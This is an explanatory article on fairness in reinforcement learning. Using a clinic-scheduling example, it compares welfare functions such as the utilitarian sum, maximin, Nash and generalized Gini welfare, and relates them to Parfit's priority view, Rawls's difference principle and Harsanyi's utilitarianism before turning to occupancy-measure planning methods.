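# Fairness in reinforcement learning and its relation to welfare economics and distributive justice

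## Reinforcement learning when decisions affect many people

Fairness in reinforcement learning concerns how a system that learns by trial and error should divide benefits and burdens among the people its decisions affect. Researchers have tried reinforcement learning on traffic lights, job interviews, wireless networks, online recommendations and vaccine allocation. In each case the system makes many decisions in sequence, each decision changes the circumstances of the next, and some people may end up doing well and others badly. Many of the definitions of fairness now in use come from economists and political philosophers, who debated how to share gains and losses long before computer scientists did.

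### How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. For example, a clinic that serves three neighbourhoods might use a software scheduler to book appointments. A *state* describes the clinic at one moment, including how many patients from each neighbourhood are waiting, how urgent their cases are, and how many doctors are on duty. An *action* is a choice available to the scheduler in that state, such as giving the next free slot to a patient from the second neighbourhood. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. If routine check-ups fill today's slots, tomorrow will probably start with a longer queue of urgent cases, but some patients will recover or go elsewhere, so the change isn't certain. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current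 state and action, not on how the clinic reached that state. After each action, the scheduler receives a *reward*, a number its designer has chosen to represent success.

Taking the largest immediate reward is often a mistake. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 today and nothing tomorrow, and another brings nothing today and 2 tomorrow. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the delayed 2 is worth 1.8 today, so waiting is better, but with γ = 0.4 it is worth 0.8, so taking the 1 is better.

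A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its *value* from a starting state s₀ is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Equivalently, the value of a state is the reward expected now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This form lets an algorithm credit an action for its later effects. When γ is below 1 and rewards have a maximum, the value cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the value is at most 10.

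A designer who knows all the transition probabilities and rewards can work out the best policy by calculation. In reinforcement learning the system lacks that knowledge and has to acquire it by acting. It must therefore *explore*, trying actions whose results are uncertain, as well as *exploit* what it has already found to work. (The simplest case, with a single state and a repeated choice among options of unknown worth, goes by the name of a multi-armed bandit.)

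Exploration matters for fairness because the people on whom a system has little data are often those whom earlier decisions excluded. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) uses hiring as its running example and reports a study in which Li and colleagues ran an exploring algorithm on records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. The algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview. Its selections were also better, judged by how many candidates the firm would eventually hire. Supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases and applies it to new ones, also raised hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These results come from only one firm. Exploration can also disadvantage individuals. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and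 colleagues, 2026) points out that its randomness can give two similar applicants different outcomes, which by some criteria might breach European non-discrimination law.

### One reward for each beneficiary

The model does not specify whose good the reward measures, and very often it is the operator's. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the model with a lender. The states are income levels, the actions are accepting and rejecting, and the reward is the bank's profit. The applicants' incomes affect the decision, but the objective does not measure whether a loan benefits them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates the decision-maker's reward from the applicants' utility because their interests may differ.

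Maximising the sum of everyone's rewards does not ensure fairness, because the highest total may come at the expense of a few people. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated road junction of eight lanes. A controller that minimised the expected wait over all lanes achieved an average of 420.72 simulator steps, but the waits were quite unequal across lanes. A controller that gave extra weight to the worst-served lanes averaged 427.05 steps, about 1.5 per cent more, and spread the waiting far more evenly. Weng presents this result as preliminary, and the increase in average wait might well be larger at other junctions.

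The remedy is to stop adding. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, keep the states, actions, transitions and discount factor as they were but replace the single reward with a list of g rewards, one for each *beneficiary*. They chose that word to separate the people who live with the results from the agent that acts. A beneficiary can be a person or a group. Beneficiary i has a reward function of its own, Rᵢ, and so a value of its own:

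$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad i = 1, \dots, g$$

One policy still applies to everyone, but it now yields a *value profile*, the list (V₁, V₂, …, V_g), instead of a single number.

Let the clinic scheduler have four policies to choose from, with these profiles:

| Policy | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Third neighbourhood | Total |
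|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

To give the figures a concrete meaning, say that a neighbourhood earns a reward of 1 on any day when the clinic sees all its urgent patients and 0 on any other day, with γ = 0.9. Perfect service for ever is then worth 10. Under A the first two neighbourhoods always get it, while the third has a one-in-ten chance of it each day. Under B every neighbourhood has a six-in-ten chance each day. The scheduler must commit itself to one of the four and may not toss a coin between them. (If it could, an even chance of A or B would have the expected profile (8, 8, 3.5), and it is a separate dispute whether a fair chance makes up for an unequal result.)

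Unlike single numbers, lists do not always fall into an order. If a new policy leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, the change is a *Pareto improvement*, and it is hard to see who could object. This test eliminates D, since B and C each give all three neighbourhoods more, but it does not rank A, B and C. Moving from A to B takes 4 from each of the first two neighbourhoods and gives the third 5 more. Moving from B to C gives the first neighbourhood 3 more and the second 1 more, but takes 2 from the third. A is not even a Pareto improvement on D, because the third neighbourhood would drop from 3 to 1.

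Policies on which no Pareto improvement is possible make up the *Pareto front*, which multi-objective reinforcement learning sets out to compute. Weng doubts that this is very useful, because the front can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, a system that acts without supervision has to follow a single policy, and Pareto-optimality does not require fairness. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that methods for finding the front often neglect equitable treatment of the users.

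A has the largest total, and B treats the neighbourhoods identically. C's total is one point lower than A's, but the third neighbourhood gets four times as much as it does under A. D looks like a poor choice, but if fairness means only equality, it is exactly as fair as B. Choosing the fairest of A, B and C requires a judgement, beyond the arithmetic, about how to weigh one neighbourhood's loss against another's gain.

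### What, among whom, by what rule, over what period

A definition of fairness for the clinic must specify what the scheduler distributes, among whom, by what rule, and over what period. Keeping these questions separate helps because two definitions that seem to conflict may address different ones.

The table shows how each policy distributes value, meaning total discounted reward. The clinic could instead count appointments, hours of waiting or improvements in health, and the four policies might then rank differently. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with the same title as Weng's paper, collect definitions of fairness that concern network bandwidth, a share of the recommendations on a website, or the distance that a service robot keeps from people. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, add accuracy, which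 is a scarce good where people benefit from correct predictions about themselves. Whoever chooses the model decides who gets it.

Judgments of fairness also depend on whom they compare. The table gives each neighbourhood equal weight, whatever its population. A looks much worse if the third neighbourhood has ten times as many people as the other two together, and perhaps better if it has only a dozen residents. A neighbourhood's average can also hide a badly served minority. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) allows a person to belong to several groups at once and to move between groups over time. In its simulations of hiring and fraud detection, fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, nor the reverse. Some papers do not apply fairness to people at all. Reuel and Ma describe one in which it means balance among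 several objectives of a single agent.

Cimpean and colleagues score a policy by the negative of the gap in treatment between two groups or individuals, so a perfect score is zero. On the neighbourhoods' values, B and D both score zero. Rosenfeld and Xu object to fairness constraints in general because such constraints can make benefits equal but cannot express how much benefit there is. A welfare function, which turns the whole profile of values into one number, can take account of both equality and the amount of benefit.

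A discounted total doesn't show when benefits arrive. If the clinic gave the first neighbourhood perfect service for nine days and then never saw its urgent patients again, the total with γ = 0.9 would be about 6.1, slightly more than the 6 that a neighbourhood gets under B from a steady six-in-ten chance for ever. Few residents would regard the two as equivalent. Reuel and Ma find that researchers have often treated fairness as something to achieve by the final step, and they call for guarantees throughout the run. Lee and colleagues give a legal reason for such guarantees, since temporarily unfair decisions may conflict with non-discrimination rules even if the long-run outcome looks fair.

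### Three traditions and an unsettled vocabulary

The answers come from welfare economics, distributive justice and fair machine learning. Edgeworth, Marshall, Pareto and Pigou formalized welfare economics between the 1880s and the 1920s, and Arrow and Sen reworked it in the second half of the twentieth century. In Rosenfeld and Xu's history, the field divides the assessment of an economy into efficiency, which means reaching the Pareto front, and equity, which means preferring some points on the front to others. Distributive justice is a part of political philosophy that concerns what people can claim from one another and why. Its modern landmark is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which shows particular concern for the least advantaged and is the book in this tradition that computer scientists cite most readily. Fair machine learning is much younger. It began with single classifications,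 such as whether to grant a loan, and studies how to assess whether a classifier treats groups equally or treats similar individuals alike. Reuel and Ma date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning to a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues. Researchers moved in this direction partly because of evidence, reviewed by Gajane and colleagues, that a fairness constraint imposed once, without regard for later effects, can harm the groups it should protect.

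Researchers have drawn many definitions of fairness from these three sources. Reuel and Ma call these definitions "highly inconsistent" and add that some exclude one another. Two definitions from their survey conflict in the clinic example. The first is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the beneficiaries' values divided by their mean, where lower is fairer. It is 0 for B and D, 0.38 for C and 0.74 for A, so A is the least fair of the four policies. The second, from Jabbari and colleagues, is that a system may never favour an option with a lower long-term reward over one with a higher long-term reward. If the operator's reward is the total in the last column and each policy counts as one option, this rule permits only A.

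Reuel and Ma give two reasons for the inconsistency. Most papers tailor their definition to a single application, such as household devices or network traffic, and the definitions come from outside fields that disagree among themselves. Gajane and colleagues had already drawn a similar division between work that tries to counter discrimination in society and work that tries to satisfy a stated constraint when allocating a resource, as in video streaming. Reuel and Ma do not expect the field to settle on one definition, since the right choice depends on context. They are more critical of the lack of a structured way to choose, which they say often leaves researchers' choices arbitrary and without "sufficient justification". They base this criticism on their reading of the field and do not count how many papers fail to defend their definition.

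Later work confirms that fairness metrics vary, but gives less support to the criticism that they are chosen without justification. In a survey published in a journal in 2025, Gohar and colleagues note that researchers use "temporal", "sequential" and "dynamic" fairness interchangeably for different things. The thirteen entries in their comparison of methods use eight different metrics, but the survey does not accuse anyone of choosing a metric without justification. Cimpean and colleagues still found in 2025 that most approaches in reinforcement learning adopt a single notion of fairness for a single application. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which covers software of all kinds, likewise ties fairness to context and describes researchers trying one metric after another to find one that fits. New papers still use different criteria. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning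 via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues use demographic parity, which asks for equal rates of favourable treatment between groups, and counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have fared the same with a different sex or ethnicity. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its criterion from welfare economics instead.

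## Welfare functions and what they say about inequality

Papers that take their idea of fairness from welfare economics rank policies with a welfare function, which can compare even policies that the Pareto test leaves unranked. To do so, the function must specify how much a gain to one neighbourhood counts against a loss to another, and common formulas differ widely on this.

### The formulas

The utilitarian welfare function adds up the values:

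$$W_{\text{sum}}(V) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} V_i$$

A ranks highest by the sum because it has the largest total. Some authors use the average instead, which gives the same ranking as long as the number of beneficiaries is fixed.

*Maximin* looks only at the worst-off beneficiary:

$$W_{\min}(V) = \min_i V_i$$

B now comes first with 6, followed by C with 4, D with 3 and A with 1. Maximin puts D above A even though A gives two of the three neighbourhoods more than three times as much as D does.

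*Leximin* adds a way of breaking ties. Write V↑ₖ for the k-th lowest value in a profile. Leximin compares the two lowest values, moves on to the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on:

$$V \succ U \quad \text{if} \quad V^{\uparrow}_k > U^{\uparrow}_k \ \text{ at the first } k \text{ where they differ}$$

The clinic's four policies have four different minimums, so leximin ranks them as maximin does. Suppose, though, that somebody found a fifth policy, E, with the profile (8, 6, 6). Maximin treats E and B as equally good, while leximin prefers E. (Strictly speaking leximin is an ordering and not a function, because no single number can reproduce it for all profiles.)

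*Nash welfare* multiplies the values:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(V) = \prod_{i=1}^{g} V_i$$

C has the highest product, 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, compared with 216 for B, 100 for A and 27 for D. A given proportional gain raises the product by the same amount whoever receives it, so an extra point raises it more when it goes to someone who has little. Under A, raising the third neighbourhood from 1 to 2 would double the product, while raising the first from 10 to 11 would add only a tenth. If anyone gets 0, the product is 0. The best-known axiomatic case for the product concerns rewards on different scales.

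The *power means* form a family that contains the average, the minimum and, in effect, the product:

$$W_p(V) = \left( \frac{1}{g} \sum_{i=1}^{g} V_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the g-th root of the product, which ranks profiles as Nash welfare does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Engineers usually write the family as *alpha fairness*, with α = 1 − p:

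$$W_\alpha(V) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha} \displaystyle\sum_i V_i^{\,1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1 \\[2mm] \displaystyle\sum_i \log V_i & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

The scores differ from those of the power mean, but the ranking is the same. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe α as controlling the trade-off between efficiency and equity, with the sum at one end and maximin at the other. At the clinic, policy A scores highest if α is below about 0.22, C from there up to about 1.87, and B above that.

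In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson interpreted the power mean as the level that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal profile. With α = 1, A is as good as 4.64 for every neighbourhood. Its average is 7, so by this measure inequality wastes about a third of what A provides. C is as good as 6.32 for every neighbourhood, against an average of 6.67, a loss of 5 per cent.

*Generalized Gini welfare*, which Weng takes from a 1981 paper by John Weymark, sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives larger weights to the lower ones:

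$$G_w(V) = \sum_{k=1}^{g} w_k V^{\uparrow}_k, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_g \ge 0$$

Generalized Gini welfare is named after the Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two beneficiaries drawn at random, divided by the mean. The coefficient is 0.29 for A, 0.17 for C and 0 for both B and D. It doesn't distinguish B from D because it measures only inequality. Multiplying the mean by one minus the coefficient also accounts for the amount of benefit, and gives scores of 5 for A, 6 for B, 5.56 for C and 3 for D. With three beneficiaries, generalized Gini welfare with weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 gives these same scores.

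Other weights give other winners:

| Welfare function | A | B | C | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 21 | 18 | 20 | 9 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Nash welfare | 100 | 216 | 252 | 27 | C |
| Gini, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 5.83 | 3.00 | B |
| Gini, weights 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 5.95 | 6.00 | 6.09 | 3.00 | C |
| Gini, weights 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 3.00 | A |

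### What the axioms settle

Economists classify welfare functions by the axioms they satisfy. The *Pareto* axiom requires the score to rise with every Pareto improvement. *Anonymity* requires that swapping two beneficiaries' values leave the score unchanged, so (10, 10, 1) and (1, 10, 10) score the same. The *Pigou–Dalton principle* requires the score to rise after any Pigou–Dalton transfer, which moves some welfare from a better-off beneficiary to a worse-off one without reversing their order. In symbols, if Vᵢ < Vⱼ and 0 < ε ≤ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)/2, then adding ε to Vᵢ and subtracting it from Vⱼ must raise W.

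Weng argues that a fair learning system needs all three axioms. The sum fails the Pigou–Dalton principle because moving 2 points from the first neighbourhood to the third under C would change the profile to (7, 7, 6) but leave the total at 20. Maximin fails two of the axioms. Its value stays the same when a transfer from the first neighbourhood to the second turns C into (8, 8, 4), and also when B is replaced by E, which is a Pareto improvement. Leximin satisfies all three, but Weng finds another fault in it. However many people there are, leximin ranks a profile in which everyone has 1 above one in which one person has 0 and all the others have 100. Nash welfare, the power means with p below 1, and generalized Gini welfare with positive and strictly decreasing weights satisfy all three axioms as long as every value is positive.

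Cousins and colleagues require only that a transfer to a worse-off beneficiary never lower the score, so the sum and maximin qualify again. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, likewise admit maximin, but also require the welfare function to return c when everyone has the same value c. They need this condition because they weigh the welfare of participants, such as taxi drivers, against the reward of the platform that dispatches them. Nash welfare gives B a score of 216, which is hard to compare with a platform's reward, but the cube root of that score is 6, which is on the same scale as the values themselves. Tu and colleagues also prove that if the participants are interchangeable, a system whose policy treats them symmetrically can maximise any welfare function in their class by maximising the average. The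 choice of function therefore matters most where beneficiaries differ, as the clinic's neighbourhoods do.

The axioms settle very little for the clinic. The Pareto axiom rules out D, but all three sets of Gini weights in the table satisfy all three axioms, and each set ranks a different one of A, B and C highest. The Pigou–Dalton principle doesn't help because it covers only transfers in which nothing is lost, and moving from A to B takes 8 points from the first two neighbourhoods and gives the third only 5. People who care about equality disagree about whether that gain justifies the loss.

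The answer depends on the weights. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a point for the worst-off neighbourhood counts 1.6 times as much as a point for the best-off, and A ranks first. If the ratio rises to about 2, C ranks first; at 3, with the first set of weights in the table, B does. Data on queues or urgent cases could not show which ratio is correct, because the ratio reflects how much the designer thinks a badly served neighbourhood's gain should matter. Rosenfeld and Xu treat setting welfare weights as a value judgement and stress that choosing equal weights is one too.

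Rosenfeld and Xu, however, let a planner attach a weight to a person's characteristics, such as a low income or membership of a disadvantaged group, which deliberately breaks anonymity. A Gini weight instead attaches to a position in the ranking, whoever occupies it, so the third neighbourhood gets the largest weight under A only because it ranks lowest there.

### Utilitarianism, priority and equality

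A utilitarian holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of benefits, no matter who receives them. A utilitarian may still favour equal *resources*, because an extra appointment may well do more good in a neighbourhood that has few and so add more to the total. But the values in the clinic's table already measure benefit, and a utilitarian has no preference about how benefit itself is distributed, except perhaps to break a tie.

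*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995), based on a lecture the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in 1991, distinguishes concern for equality itself from the *priority view*, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit compares the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down but would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Likewise, on the priority view, a benefit to a badly-off person matters more because that person's level is low in absolute terms, and it would matter just as much if no one were better off.

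Alpha fairness with α above 0 fits this description closely. It passes each beneficiary's value through a curve that flattens as the value rises, then adds up the results. With α = 0.5, the curve is the square root, up to a constant factor. Moving a neighbourhood from 4 to 5 then adds √5 − √4, or about 0.24, whatever the other neighbourhoods have.

Generalized Gini welfare differs because the weight on a neighbourhood's gain depends on how it ranks against the others. Under C the third neighbourhood has 4 and is the worst-off, so with the middle set of weights an extra half point for it has a weight of 0.45. If the other two neighbourhoods had 3 and 2, the third would be the best-off and the same half point would have a weight of 0.22, even though the third neighbourhood would still have 4. Cousins and colleagues call both families "prioritarian", but by Parfit's definition only the power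 means are, because a concern with how people compare with each other is egalitarian.

The same curve can express either a factual claim or a moral one. A designer who takes the square root of the number of appointments may be claiming that extra appointments bring less and less benefit, which is a factual claim that a utilitarian can make. Taking the square root of the benefit itself is a moral claim that benefits matter less the better off the recipient is. Parfit calls the first diminishing marginal utility and the second diminishing marginal moral importance. Designers can easily confuse the two. In their mortgage example, Chen and Hooker allow that a loan may benefit a poorer applicant more. A bank that builds this into its measure of utility and then applies alpha fairness gives poorer applicants extra weight twice, for separate reasons. That may be right, but the bank should be aware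 that it is doing so.

### Levelling down

A *telic* egalitarian, in Parfit's vocabulary, believes that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Most telic egalitarians also care about how much benefit there is. Suppose the clinic replaces C with D, which leaves every neighbourhood worse off but removes all the inequality. A telic egalitarian must accept that D is better than C in one respect. Parfit gives a starker case, in which somebody blinds the sighted and does the blind no good. Many people find it absurd that this would be an improvement in any respect, and Parfit calls this the *levelling-down objection*. The priority view avoids the objection because it attaches no value to equality as such.

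Some egalitarians accept the implication. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. He adds that this is no reason to blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters."

A welfare function that satisfies the Pareto axiom never recommends levelling down, since it always ranks C above D. Parfit (2012) argues that this doesn't answer the levelling-down objection, because a theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse even when its overall verdicts are right. The Gini formula supports his point. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, A's score of 5 can be described as a weighted sum of three values or as the mean, 7, minus a penalty of 2 for inequality. Someone who rejects levelling down could accept the first description and object to the second, although the arithmetic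 is identical. We can't tell from rankings alone whether the objection succeeds, because it concerns the reasons behind them.

Parfit also describes a case, the *Divided World*, where equality cannot have any good effects because the two halves of humanity do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the equal world because the other is unequal, and a believer in priority can prefer it because it is better for the worse-off half. Nash welfare narrowly favours the unequal world, since the square root of 100 × 200 is about 141, while alpha fairness with α = 2 favours the equal one. Parfit admits that neither the priority view nor views that balance equality against the total specify how much extra weight to give the worse off. These arguments therefore offer reasons for using a concave welfare function but do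 not determine α.

*Deontic* egalitarians, who hold a third position, object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing, for example when an official favours one neighbourhood for no good reason. They would need to know how A's profile came about to say whether it was unjust. No welfare function can express this position, because its only input is the three numbers. It must treat (10, 10, 1) the same whether it results from favouritism or from an unavoidable shortage of doctors across the river.

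### Why maximin is not the difference principle

Computer scientists often trace maximin to Rawls. Cousins and colleagues say it draws on Rawlsian theory, and Chen and Hooker say it is based on his *difference principle*. Maximin resembles that principle, but the principle, as Rawls states it in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), concerns different things and applies under conditions that the maximin formula omits.

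Rawls proposes two principles of justice. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties compatible with the same scheme for everyone, including freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. That last requirement, the difference principle, ranks below equal liberty and fair opportunity. Rawls does not allow a society to trade away basic liberties for economic gains, even if the poorest would gain most. Maximin over rewards has no such ranking, so if a reward function counted both liberty and income, maximin would favor a policy that cut everyone's liberty but raised the lowest score.

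The two also distribute different things. A reinforcement learning system's values can measure anything its designer likes. Rawls counts *primary goods*, which are things people need as free and equal citizens whatever else they want from life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He classes health as a natural good, which social institutions influence but control less directly. He uses primary goods partly because they make comparison easier. Applying the difference principle only requires identifying the least advantaged group and knowing whether it would do better or worse, not measuring how far it is below the others.

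The most serious mismatch is in scope. The difference principle governs the basic structure of society, Rawls's term for its constitution and main economic and social institutions, and it compares the life prospects of people in typical social positions, such as unskilled workers and entrepreneurs. Rawls expressly excludes cases where someone decides how to divide goods among needy people they know, and warns that intuitions about such cases "may be a poor guide" to the design of society. An appointment scheduler looks much more like these excluded cases. Its designer can still adopt maximin, but will need an argument other than Rawls's authority.

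Even where the difference principle applies, it draws a distinction that maximin does not. Suppose the poorest members of two societies are equally badly off. In the first, the rich could become richer in ways that would also help the poor. In the second, the rich have so much that reducing their advantages would help the poor. Maximin gives both societies the same score, but Rawls calls only the second unjust. He describes the first as just throughout, though not the best just arrangement.

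In the book, Rawls reserves "maximin" for a rule of choice under uncertainty and gives his principle of justice a different name. Shenoy and Martin list articles from 1974 onwards in which he describes the difference principle as a maximin principle, but in one of them, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insists that the criterion of equity and the rule of choice are "two very different things." There is more reason to associate leximin with Rawls than Weng's brief attribution suggests, since the book states a "lexical difference principle" that works in the same way, though Rawls thought that actual societies would hardly ever need it.

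### The argument from the veil of ignorance

Rawls's best-known argument for his principles imagines people choosing them without knowing who they will be. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The principles of justice are those that free and equal people would agree to in a fair initial situation.
2. A fair situation prevents people from tailoring the principles to their own advantage. They must choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their class, talents, aims in life and attitude to risk.
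3. Each of them wants as large a share of primary goods as possible.
4. They have no sound basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any given position.
5. They care little about gains above the minimum that Rawls's two principles would guarantee, and the alternatives could land them in positions they could not accept.
6. In these conditions it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
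7. They would therefore choose the two principles over a principle of maximising average utility.

The second premise rests on Rawls's moral claim that nobody deserves to be born into a rich family or with rare abilities. He concludes that such facts should not influence what people agree to.

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same kind of thought experiment before Rawls published on the subject, and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. Harsanyi replaces the fourth premise with the assumption that the impartial chooser has an equal chance of being each member of society. On the standard theory, a rational person facing known risks maximises expected utility. With n people and a 1/n chance of being each, the chooser's expected utility is the average utility in the society. Cousins and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a story about a demon who designs a society and an angel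 who banishes the demon into it. The demon should maximise average welfare if the angel picks its place at random, and minimum welfare if the angel always picks the worst place.

At the clinic, Harsanyi's chooser would pick A if the three neighbourhoods had the same number of residents, with an expected value of 7 against 6.67 for C and 6 for B. But the chooser has an equal chance of being each person, so population size matters. If the first two neighbourhoods are the same size and the third has ten times as many residents as both together, the expected value of A drops to about 1.8 and that of C to about 4.4, both well below B's. Utilitarianism and maximin then both choose B. The sum over neighbourhoods, which chose A, is not utilitarian about people because it ignores how many live in each neighbourhood.

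Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one example, someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York is offered an excellent one in Chicago but would have to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York. In a moral example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin favours treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks most people would treat the other.

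Rawls has an answer to each example. He never proposed maximin as a rule for ordinary risks. The traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job, so premises 4 and 5 are false in that case. The doctor is dividing a particular good between known people, and the difference principle does not cover such cases. This second reply seems a little too convenient, since it protects the principle by excluding the cases where people's judgments are firmest.

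Rawls also denies that the case for the difference principle depends on fear of risk. Economists noticed early on that an infinitely cautious person would choose maximin. If people behind the veil have an equal chance of ending up in any position, α measures their caution: a person with α near 0 chooses A, a moderately cautious one chooses C, and a very cautious one chooses B. Rawls replies that he assumes no extreme attitude to risk, and in his 1974 article he promises reasons for the criterion that are "completely independent" of the rule of choice. One such reason is that people must be able to keep the agreement once the veil lifts. Those at the bottom may struggle to keep supporting a society in which they must accept less so that others can have more.

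Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than decision theory. On his reading, Harsanyi assigns equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, in which every individual's utility is added into one total. Rawls leaves out the probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people. If Moehler is right, adopting the fourth premise is a moral choice, much like choosing Gini weights.

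Rawls later made more modest claims for this part of the theory. In a preface dated 1990, he distinguishes two comparisons. The first is between his two principles as a whole and average utility, and he thinks the argument for his principles is strong, mainly because of the basic liberties. The second keeps liberty and fair opportunity in place and replaces only the difference principle with average utility. He still prefers the difference principle here but calls the case for it "less evident". A designer's choice between maximin and the sum for a clinic is much closer to the second comparison. The designer also knows how many people live in each neighbourhood, which undercuts premise 4, and the residents would surely care whether they get service every day or only six days in ten, which undercuts premise 5.

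## Finding policies that maximise a welfare function

The welfare function only had to rank the four profiles in the clinic's table. A real scheduler has no such list and must choose from infinitely many policies, because a policy's probabilities can vary continuously. The problem is to find the policy with the best profile without trying them all.

Standard algorithms cannot simply take welfare as their reward, because they rely on rewards that add up over time. Suppose a clinic can serve only one of two neighbourhoods each day, and the neighbourhood it serves gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. If the clinic alternates for two days, each neighbourhood gets a total of 1, but the lower reward is 0 on both days, so a learner whose reward was the daily minimum would gain nothing by alternating. The welfare function therefore has to apply to the beneficiaries' totals. Most of the methods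 below apply it to expected totals. Averaging the welfare of the totals that actually occur is a different objective and can favour a different policy.

### Planning with occupancy measures

The planning problem becomes much easier when its unknowns are frequencies. The *occupancy measure* d of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$d(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right]$$

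The entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. But not every table of non-negative numbers with that sum describes a possible policy, because a policy can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. If p(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, then

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = p(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

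These equations are linear in d. Conversely, any non-negative d that satisfies them belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the sum of d over all actions in s. Each beneficiary's value is linear in d as well, since it is just the reward for each state and action times the frequency:

$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

The planner can therefore look for the d that maximises W(V₁, …, V_g) subject to the linear equations. If W is concave, this is a convex programme, so any local maximum is also a global one. The sum, the minimum, the power means and generalized Gini welfare are all concave, and so is the logarithm of Nash welfare, which the planner can maximise instead of Nash welfare itself. Cousins and colleagues show that if W has a bounded slope, standard methods come within any chosen margin of the best welfare in time polynomial in the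 numbers of states, actions and beneficiaries.

Generalized Gini welfare allows a further simplification. Pairing the largest weight with the lowest value gives a smaller weighted sum than any other pairing, so

$$G_w(V) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i} w_{\sigma(i)} V_i$$

where σ runs over all the orders in which the weights could be assigned. To maximise this, the planner maximises a new variable z and requires z to be no larger than any of those sums. Everything is now linear, and the result is a linear programme, a kind of problem that commercial software solves routinely. Three neighbourhoods need only 6 of these constraints, but ten need 3,628,800. A more compact version uses the sum of the k lowest values, L_k:

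$$G_w(V) = \sum_{k=1}^{g} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, L_k, \qquad L_k = \max_{t}\left[k t - \sum_i \max(0,\, t - V_i)\right]$$

with w_{g+1} = 0. This needs about g² constraints, or a hundred for ten neighbourhoods.

### Three small problems

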